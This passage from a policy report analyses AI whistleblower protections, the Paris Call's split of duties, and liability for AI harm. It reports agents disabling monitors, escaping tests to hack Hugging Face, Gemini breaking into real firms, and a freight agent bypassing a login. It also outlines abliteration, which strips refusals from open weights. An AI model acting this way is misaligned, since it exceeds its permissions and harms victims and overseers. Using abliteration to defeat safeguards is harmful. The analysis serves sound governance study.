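California's SB 53 protects a much smaller group: employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who is eligible. A safety researcher is covered, but a salesperson who comes across a document revealing such a risk probably isn't. Covered employees can report to a manager, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports.

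SB 53 also protects only a narrow range of disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it. California's general employment law covers other staff, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee as of June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Members of Congress were still arguing over the defence bill's contents on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove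 US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

Under Grassley's bill, a worker could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. They say the amendment added contractors, but according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the original bill already covered independent contractors. A worker who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue. No contract could waive these rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

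| | EU directive | SB 53 | Grassley's bill | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Nearly anyone with a work-related link | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees and "other relevant stakeholders" |
| Subject | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Breaches of SB 53; dangers from catastrophic risk | Security failures, breaches of law, "substantial and specific" dangers | "Systemic risks" |
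| Recipient | Company or authorities; the public in some cases | Company, Attorney General or federal authority | Company, Congress or federal authorities | Channels that governments offer |
| Remedy | Reinstatement and back pay | Court order against the retaliation, and legal costs | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |

A few states also protect whistleblowers who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues mention only New York, but LawAI, a legal research institute, cites a similar rule in Illinois. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

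### Contractors and evaluators

Suppose a contractor who reviews transcripts for a developer notices that agents have been switching off a monitor, and her manager tells her to ignore it. She easily qualifies as one of the Paris Call's "other relevant stakeholders". In France, she could report this to the authorities with full protection if she reasonably believed that the developer was breaching its duty to control systemic risks. In California, SB 53 would not protect her, because she is not the developer's employee. She could still send the Attorney General a tip, but the developer might end her contract.

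An outside evaluator is in a weaker position, because it has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and needs the developer's permission to continue its work. Under the EU directive, such an agreement cannot remove the right to report a breach, and cancelling the evaluator's contract over a report would count as retaliation. Declining to invite the evaluator back would be much harder to challenge. METR and Redwood Research are American, so the directive probably doesn't cover their agreements, and SB 53 doesn't cover them either. The Call's promise against "legal" retaliation clearly applies to a lawsuit over such an agreement, but the United States didn't make that promise.

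Employees who talk to evaluators may have no protection. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They denied giving confidential information to outsiders. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang's case may be different. She said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes (Koch, Turner and Scorah, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

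In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI explains that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. The Call would not have helped the three researchers, because its channels lead to governments. It is also unclear whether they were whistleblowers, since nobody outside the dispute knows exactly what they shared.

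### Borders and lawful dangers

A safety engineer in Amsterdam might work for an American developer. The United States did not sign the Call, but the Netherlands did, and the Dutch government's promise applies regardless of the developer's home country. The EU directive protects her as well. Koivula and Koch write that it covers people based in the EU who report breaches of EU law, even if they have a non-EU contract. A Dutch court could order the local subsidiary to take her back.

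Her shares in the American parent company would be harder to protect. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law offered him little help.

A colleague of the engineer's in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's tool, because the Office supervises models available in the EU. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the Office could not protect the colleague from retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, suggests that some American insiders may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They would probably need to report something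 linked to securities law, such as a company misleading its investors about safety.

Concerns about conduct that breaks no law are the hardest to fit into these protections. The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring could have claimed protection under SB 53 only if they saw a breach of that law or a catastrophic danger. In the EU, they could have argued that poor monitoring breached the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, and they would have needed only a reasonable belief that it did. However, the tests in question were internal, and Koivula and Koch find it unclear whether risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model qualify.

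The Call's protection for whistleblowers does not depend on a breach of the law, so a government that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not keep its promise. France and the Netherlands are closer to keeping it than the directive alone would make them, because their national laws also cover certain threats to the public interest. Since 1998, Britain has protected workers who report dangers to health and safety, though how strongly depends on whom they tell.

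### Leaks and mistaken reports

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. A whistleblower could reveal how a company trains its models, or give an attacker useful details about its computers. At least some of the information in the OpenAI case concerned the design of the company's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A team that expects leaks may well write less down.

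Official channels answer much of this objection, because the information goes to people with a duty to protect it. The EU directive allows whistleblowers to disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. A report that a monitor doesn't work rarely needs to include the model's weights or instructions for making a weapon. Attackers could still target an inbox full of reports about unrepaired weaknesses, so a government that opens one has to defend it. Without a trusted channel, a worried employee may turn to a journalist, which gives the company less control over its secrets.

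Employees can also be wrong. A researcher who sees only part of a project may mistake a deliberate test for a loss of control, and investigating the report would take time from the company and the regulator. Requiring proof would prevent some of these errors but would also silence people who have seen only part of a real problem. The usual compromise protects honest mistakes but not deliberate lies, and the Call's "reasonable grounds" standard follows it.

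Another way to limit mistaken reports would be to protect employees only if the company had broken its own safety policy. LawAI argues against this because it could make whistleblower protection less effective and lead to riskier conduct. A company with a vague policy would be less exposed to whistleblowing than one with a strict policy. The laws LawAI cites instead base protection on how serious and likely the danger is.

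There is little evidence yet of how often people use the AI channels. The AI Office does not appear to have published any figures for its tool, which has been open for a year. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about reports under SB 53 every year from 2027. In finance, the SEC's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch. But the SEC pays successful informants a share of the money, and neither the EU directive nor SB 53 provides for such payments.

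## What developers and governments are each responsible for

A whistleblower can report that a developer has neglected a duty only if it is clear what the duty is and who has it. In the Paris Call's second commitment, the signatories affirm "responsibility and accountability" for every actor in the AI ecosystem, "based on their role", but they list duties only for governments and the developers of frontier models.

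### Task, accountability and liability

A person or organisation is responsible for a task if they have to do it. They are accountable if they have to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it, and liable if the law requires them to compensate for harm.

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can hack, and the engineer whose job is to keep the test offline makes a mistake that lets the agent into a hospital's computers. The engineer was responsible for that task. The developer is accountable if a regulator can demand an explanation and act on it, and liable if it has to pay for the damage. It can be accountable without being liable, and vice versa. If the developer had hired another firm to run the test, each company might have assumed that the other was keeping the agent offline.

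The Call's second commitment mixes the three ideas. In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, most of the developers' duties are tasks, such as having a way to shut a model down. Accountability also requires a body that developers answer to, and the signatories identify one only for safety standards, which "competent national authorities" oversee. They mention "independent oversight" of a developer's governance but don't say who would carry it out. If a developer fails to disclose a risk it knows about, the Call does not specify who would hold it accountable.

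The clause for governments covers "responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages". One of its aims is to protect the people affected, which after a disaster mostly means compensating them. The signatories never use the word "liability", so a government could claim to have met the clause by passing a compensation law, or by naming an official to whom companies must explain themselves, which would not by itself compensate victims.

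### The duties and their strength

| Who | Duty | Strength | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Ensure compliance with safety standards, under national oversight and with outside evaluation | Commit | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Governments | Make the law clear on who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders | Recognise the need | No date |
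| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Commit | No recipient or format |
| Developers | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Commit | "Where appropriate", proportionate to the risk, and in line with existing practices |
| Developers | Have mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Commit | Only operations within their control |
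| Developers | Address the removal or circumvention of safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | Must preserve the benefits of open-weight models |
| Developers | Manage risks continuously, monitor new capabilities, test models internally and protect internal reporting | Recognise the importance | None |
| Developers | Set up clear governance with adequate resources and independent oversight | Committed to "working on" it | No date |

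The first duty is the hardest to assign. It begins with "we", so it covers both governments and companies, even though governments write standards and check compliance while companies comply with them. If a country has no standard for frontier models, its government can say it is waiting for industry to develop one, and the companies can say there is nothing to comply with.

The commitment on evaluation is weaker than its verb suggests, because it lets developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" also allows companies to keep doing what they already do, so a developer that gives evaluators two days with a finished model could continue to do so.

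The shutdown commitment is more substantial. It expressly covers training and internal use, where lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act applies, and it would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But developers promise only to have a shutdown mechanism, and the signatories set no conditions for using it. It is also little help if the developer hasn't noticed anything wrong. OpenAI's agents used their message board for days without the company stopping them.

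Developers have promised more than governments in this commitment. The only clause addressed to governments alone starts with "recognize the need", so no government has promised to change a law. One likely reason is that a head of government can't promise how a parliament will vote, but governments could have committed to propose a law by a given date.

### How the AI Act divides the roles

The AI Act also assigns duties by role, but it defines each role by what someone does with a model or system, so a company can have more than one role.

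The provider develops a model or an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. If a model has systemic risk, its provider also has the duties in Article 55.

The deployer uses an AI system in its professional activities. If the system is high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer notices a serious incident, it has to inform the provider and the authorities. These duties take effect at the same time as the other postponed high-risk rules. For other systems, a deployer has few duties, mostly about transparency, such as labelling deepfakes.

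Someone who modifies a system or model may also become a provider. A company that substantially changes a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for the changed version, as does a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

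These rules have not settled the debate in Brussels over who should answer for harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described how the year's incidents had intensified that debate, including over harm during testing, before a product is on sale. One of Jahangir's guests, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies between a model's developer and its users.

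### An open-weight model without its safeguards

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, enough for the AI Act to presume systemic risk. The model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but a programmer in Lyon changes it so that it no longer refuses and puts the altered version online. A criminal then uses that version to attack a clinic.

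The programmer could use abliteration, a technique the signatories mention by name. It works roughly like this:

1. Run the model on requests it refuses and on harmless ones, and record its internal activity each time.
2. Subtract the average activity for the harmless requests from the average for the refused ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing.
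3. Edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

No retraining is necessary. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 400 billion parameters, 1,000 requests of 100 tokens each would take about 8 × 10^16 operations, and the editing adds little. The programmer's work therefore takes less than a hundred-millionth of the Commission's threshold for this model, which is a third of 3 × 10^25, or 10^25.

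Under the guidelines, the programmer does not become a provider, despite removing the most important safeguard. The threshold sensibly identifies people who have added a lot to a model, but it misses those who remove something from it. A company that used the altered model at work would be a deployer, with few duties unless the use was high-risk. The criminal would be breaking ordinary criminal law.

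Under the AI Act, this leaves the original developer with nearly all the responsibility for prevention. The Code of Practice calls for safeguards that hold up against attempts to train them away, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes weights has to consider such attempts before release, because it can't recall the copies.

The developer has less responsibility under the Call. By signing, the developer acknowledged the risk of abliteration and the importance of addressing it. Its shutdown commitment does not help, because it cannot control copies on other people's computers. Its commitment to disclose known risks is more promising. Developers know that people strip safeguards from open models, so a developer could reasonably be expected to test how easily the safeguards on its own models can be removed and publish the result. The signatories do not state this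 explicitly, but it is consistent with their wording.

The programmer has no duty under the Call, and neither does the website that hosts the altered model. Hugging Face, the best-known host of open models, signed the Call, but the Call has no clause about hosting. A host could label altered versions or remove the most dangerous ones, which the original developer usually can't do.

There is a good argument for the cautious wording. Researchers need open weights to study how models work, including how they refuse requests, and smaller companies build products on them. No known method reliably stops a determined person with the weights from removing safeguards, so developers couldn't keep a promise to prevent this. But they could have promised to test for it before every release.

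### An agent run by a business customer

In the second example, a freight company in Rotterdam builds an agent on a frontier model that it accesses through the developer's online service. The agent books early unloading slots at a port terminal. When the terminal's website rejects a request, the agent bypasses the login page, reads other companies' bookings and moves one of them, and a shipment of medicine arrives a day late.

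Under the AI Act, the freight company is the agent's provider, because it built the agent and put it into service, and also its deployer. Booking slots at a terminal is not normally a high-risk use, so the company has hardly any duties in either role. The Act does not require it to have a person watch the agent or to tell an authority what happened. If the agent sorted job applications instead, the company would have to do both once the high-risk rules apply.

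The developer remains responsible for the model. It has to tell customers about the model's limits and reduce systemic risks. It would also have to report a serious incident, though one late shipment probably would not qualify. The developer may not know about the event, because it can see at most what passes between the agent and the model, and some business contracts restrict even that. The freight company can see the terminal's complaint but not why the model behaved as it did.

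The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that developers who sign the Code must give customers, users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents. These developers must also search media reports, research papers and databases for incidents. The freight company may report incidents this way, but the Code does not require it to.

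Under the Call, a developer would contribute mainly by disclosing what it knows about its model before an incident happens. For example, Anthropic found that its models often work around an obstacle instead of stopping. A developer that knows this about its own model has promised to disclose it, and a customer who read the warning could give the agent narrower permissions. The signatories don't say who should receive such disclosures, but the AI Act requires providers to inform the companies that build on their models.

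The developer could also cut off the agent's access to the model, since the agent uses it through the developer's service. The developer would first have to learn of the problem, probably from the freight company, which has no duty under the Call to report it to the developer. If the freight company had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, only the company could have stopped the agent.

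### Actors without a part

Business customers, websites that host models and people who modify models are all "actors in the AI ecosystem", but none of them has a specific duty. Cloud companies have no specific duty either, though they rent out the computers that many agents run on and could switch off an agent when its developer can't. Microsoft signed the Call and runs one of the largest clouds, but the clauses cover it only as a developer. Researchers are partners in the commitments on evaluation and on information sharing, but have no duties in the commitment on responsibility.

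It makes sense to start with frontier developers, because there are few of them and a fault in one model can affect thousands of customers. Covering every business that uses an AI agent would have made the declaration much longer and perhaps impossible to agree on. But the signatories affirmed a principle for all actors, and what happens in the two examples depends largely on people they left out.

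The most surprising omission is that the signatories set no rules for how outside evaluators should handle dangerous work, such as testing how well a model can hack. The signatories want "credible, competent and independent" third-party evaluation, and developers promise to support it.

### Gemini and the outside test

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies during a test run by the security firm Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes the test as a "capture the flag" exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found credentials in a public repository and used them to reach protected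 systems. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. It told the developers in late July, and by September it said it had fixed all the problems it knew of on its side. The four developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). They told the public separately, and Google was the last to do so, on 18 September.

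Google had not planned to announce the break-ins. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt they did not require public disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months and confirmed the break-ins only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The public learned of them about four months after they happened. Google did contact the three companies, though it is unclear when. The timing of that contact matters more than the delay in telling the public, because the companies needed to change passwords.

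It is unclear who was responsible for keeping Gemini offline. Irregular ran the test, while Google supplied the model and later referred to changes its "training partner" had made, which puts the fault mainly with Irregular. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Some of these evaluations normally use the internet, so each side may have had a different idea of what was allowed. It would have taken very little effort to agree in writing on who controls the connection, who watches the model and who calls the victim.

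It was also unclear who was accountable, and no US federal law plainly required a report. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and there is no obvious culprit when an AI system acts by itself. Their claim is too broad, since the argument concerns only one statute, but it explains why a prosecutor would struggle with the Gemini case.

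Google has not signed the Paris Call, and signing would not have obliged it to act differently. What it did was consistent with every promise in the text, including those to support independent evaluation and to recognise the value of sharing timely information with governments and other companies. The Call sets out no way to report incidents to the public.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French AI safety group, said the day after the meeting that the Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. Stanciuc also points out that the Call has no shared risk limits, which are points agreed in advance at which every developer has to stop or add particular safeguards. Developers might agree, for example, not to train a model beyond a certain skill at hacking without first showing that the test environment is closed.

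Six weeks earlier, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect had written the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. AI Safety Connect is still on Canada's list of the Call's signatories, so at least one of the three groups thought the Call worth supporting without such a limit.

Each company currently chooses its own limits, as the Seoul commitments of 2024 allowed. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025 shows that companies differed even on when they would tell a government about a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than the second level of the company's security and safety standards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated,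 material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Macron justified the Call by arguing that the risks are already real and that governments, companies and researchers have to act together. In the post that Stanciuc reproduced, he wrote of safety "guaranteed by everyone's commitment" (*garantie par l'engagement de chacun*). "Guaranteed" is far too strong a word for a text without enforcement, but the argument for acting together is stronger. The Élysée's version states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. A voluntary text can also bring in companies from countries that have no AI law, and cover training and internal use without waiting for a court to interpret the AI Act.

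Another defence of voluntary promises is that they prepare for law. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that they might "bridge the gap" between practice and legislation, but that each new set also made more work for the people who had to follow it (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). This defence is persuasive only if somebody intends to legislate. In the Call, governments recognise the need for clearer law on large-scale damage but do not promise to turn the developers' commitments into rules.

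A week after the Call, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group put more weight on law in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and called for effective enforcement of the AI Act. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. The Call's evaluation clause would not provide that independence, because it depends on developers' cooperation.

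CeSIA is right that the Call has no means of enforcement. This matters less in France or Finland, where a developer that ignores the Call still faces the AI Act, than in Britain, Canada or Japan, where the Call may be the only promise a developer has made to the government about shutdown mechanisms. Penalties alone would not have solved the two examples above, because neither the programmer who removed the safeguards nor the freight company had any duties under the Call.

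### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The Call is too new to have a track record, but earlier promises offer some evidence. The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The search predates the incidents of 2026 and most of the laws that now require reports. A company may also have a plan that it doesn't publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it had used its ability to withdraw a model when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

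OpenAI's performance in 2026 suggests that an unpublished plan gives outsiders little assurance. The company learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim and sent its warning about Medicare to a public inbox. It clearly could withdraw a model, which is the kind of mechanism the Call asks for, but its plans did not ensure that it would notice an incident or tell the right people quickly.

The same companies were more forthcoming about other people's wrongdoing. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025 on spies, propagandists and other malicious users whom the company had caught. Anthropic and Google published similar accounts. These reports are useful, and they also show the companies defending the public. A report that a company's own agent had broken into a hospital would damage its reputation, so its willingness to publish one is a much better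 test of a voluntary promise to report.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish their risk policies before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with a published policy by March 2025. Mistral AI, which later signed the Paris Call, was not among the twelve.

Some speakers at the summit were dissatisfied with the published documents. Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, objected to companies writing that they "may decide" or "aim" to share information with governments. Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and languages, while others had written about more distant risks, and she doubted that anyone could easily reconcile the different responses. Hersey summed up the speakers' view of the results as patchy. These were conference remarks rather than an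 audit, but Hooker's came from a company that had made the promise and published its response.

Hooker preferred the Hiroshima process because every company got the same questions. The OECD opened a public website for the answers in February 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to submit theirs by 15 April. All four were among the first companies whose reports the OECD published later that month. Answering the questions was easy, but outsiders could at least see which companies had answered and compare their answers.

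Companies have therefore done best when a promise had a date, a fixed form and a public result. The Call's plan to publish evaluation findings in a standard format comes closest to this, though it has no date. Governments could set the same terms for the shutdown commitment without renegotiating the text. The Future of Life Institute's survey already has suitable questions. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year, including on internal systems, and had held at least one live emergency drill. Outsiders may not have checked those answers, but they are specific enough to check. The signatory governments could put the same questions to Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, set a deadline and publish the replies.

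## Liability for large-scale damage

Someone harmed by an AI system needs to know whom to sue, in which court, and what they have to prove. Promises about shutdown mechanisms and evaluations are of little use to them by then. In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, policy makers recognise that the law should "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", though they don't define "large-scale". They want this to protect the people affected, including across borders, and to give AI companies legal certainty.

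The two aims are often compatible, because a rule that sets in advance who pays helps the victim and lets the company buy insurance. They conflict over how much the developer must pay. Suppose a law limits a developer's liability for one event to €1 billion, and an agent does €5 billion of damage. The developer knows its worst case, but the victims get only 20 cents for every euro they lost. Without a limit, the victims can claim the full amount, but an insurer can hardly price the risk. The signatories do not say which aim takes priority.

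### Fault and strict liability

Under most compensation law, the victim has to show that the defendant was at fault, usually through carelessness, and that this caused the harm. Strict liability doesn't require fault. If a toaster catches fire because of a defect, its manufacturer pays even if the factory was well run. Claimants often argue both, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private Californian lawsuit that alleges strict product liability and negligence.

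Autonomous agents make fault hard to prove, especially where a law requires intent. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers only deliberate intrusions. Nobody has shown that the engineers who started OpenAI's test meant to attack Hugging Face, and a court can't convict a model. The legal position might change if staff noticed an intrusion and let it continue.

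Negligence requires no intent, but a defendant is usually liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable rather than the exact sequence of events, so a developer could be liable even if nobody predicted that agents would attack another company to fool a scoring program. Each published incident makes similar harm easier to foresee, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a model with hacking skills escaping a test.

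Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The model's training, a customer's instructions, a carelessly granted permission and the victim's unpatched server may all have contributed to the damage. The best evidence is the agent's transcript, which belongs to the developer or its customer. Running the model again may not reproduce what it did.

Even a victim who can prove that carelessness caused the loss may not recover lost income. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. An AI agent that stopped a payment network for a week would cause mostly losses of this kind.

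### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is about to apply strict liability to software. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, it extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the copy of the text on Lexaris, the old directive continues to apply to earlier products, so many models now on sale may remain under the 1985 rules.

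Some countries may also miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so an Austrian victim couldn't rely on the new rules against a company until Austria passed a law implementing them.

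The rules on evidence go some way towards solving the problem of proof:

1. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires.
2. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
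3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at any time while the developer controlled the product. Developers don't fully understand how their models behave, but that alone doesn't establish the defence, because the test is what science could have discovered, not what the developer knew. Member states can remove the defence for particular categories of product.

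The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of victims and losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

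These rules would not have helped Hugging Face even if they had applied in July. Hugging Face is a company, its servers are professional property, and the main model in the attack had not been released. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the EU market or into service there, so a test inside an American laboratory is probably exempt.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

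The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Claimants would still have had to base their claims on fault, but the directive would have made those claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Both businesses and individuals could have relied on the directive.

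The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission gave a more practical reason, that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Both can be true, since a Commission keen to cut rules has little reason to keep pursuing a proposal that governments can't agree on.

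The incidents of 2026 reopened the debate. In the European Parliament on 22 October, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, asked for a liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

Kokalari's answer is weak on this point because fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims. But reviving the 2022 text would not achieve what van Sparrentak wants either. A company harmed by an escaped test agent would still have to prove fault, and the disclosure rules would help only if the agent counted as a high-risk system. Fixing this would take a new law, probably one with strict liability for tests that reach the outside world.

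### California's lawsuit

California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible under much older laws. On 16 November, the state's Attorney General filed a complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint relies first on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and second on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

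The unfair-competition claim is partly about deception. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and failed to follow its own policies. In the complaint, the state also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

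The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Xinhua, it also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation, the penalties for two defendants would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement or each person who received one. The orders and the claim on profits could cost OpenAI much more.

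In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state is not claiming damages on behalf of Hugging Face, which would have to sue for itself. Florida's case about ChatGPT is broader, alleging negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Those claims suit a consumer product with injured users better than an escaped experiment.

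In OpenAI's public response so far, spokesperson Drew Pusateri has argued that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The first argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every developer knew that agents might misbehave in this way, it is harder for any of them to say that an attack was unforeseeable.

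### An agent in Toronto and a hospital in Lille

Suppose a medical-supplies dealer in Toronto builds a purchasing agent on a model from a developer in San Francisco. In 2027, while comparing prices, the agent gets into the network of a private hospital group in Lille and deletes prescription records to make room for its own files. The hospitals send ambulances elsewhere for four days. A patient dies on the longer journey, and the group spends €40 million on recovery. Assume that France has adopted the new product liability rules by then.

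A French court could hear the case. EU law mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU to national rules, and French rules let victims sue where the damage occurred. The claimants could also sue in the defendants' home courts, but American judges can decline a case that another country's courts are better suited to hear. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York court sent the claims against the American parent company, Union Carbide, to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

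The French court would normally apply French law. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, regardless of where the agent was running. For defective products, the first option is the law of the country where the victim lived, if the product was on sale there, and the developer sells its model in France.

The choice of defendant is harder:

| Claimant | Defendant | Likely basis | Main obstacle |
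|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's family | Developer | Strict product liability | Was this model "on the EU market" when a Toronto customer used it? |
| Patient's family | Dealer | Fault | Proving that the dealer was careless |
| Hospital group | Developer | Fault | Evidence in California |
| Hospital group | Dealer | Fault | Evidence in Toronto, and a defendant that may not have €40 million |

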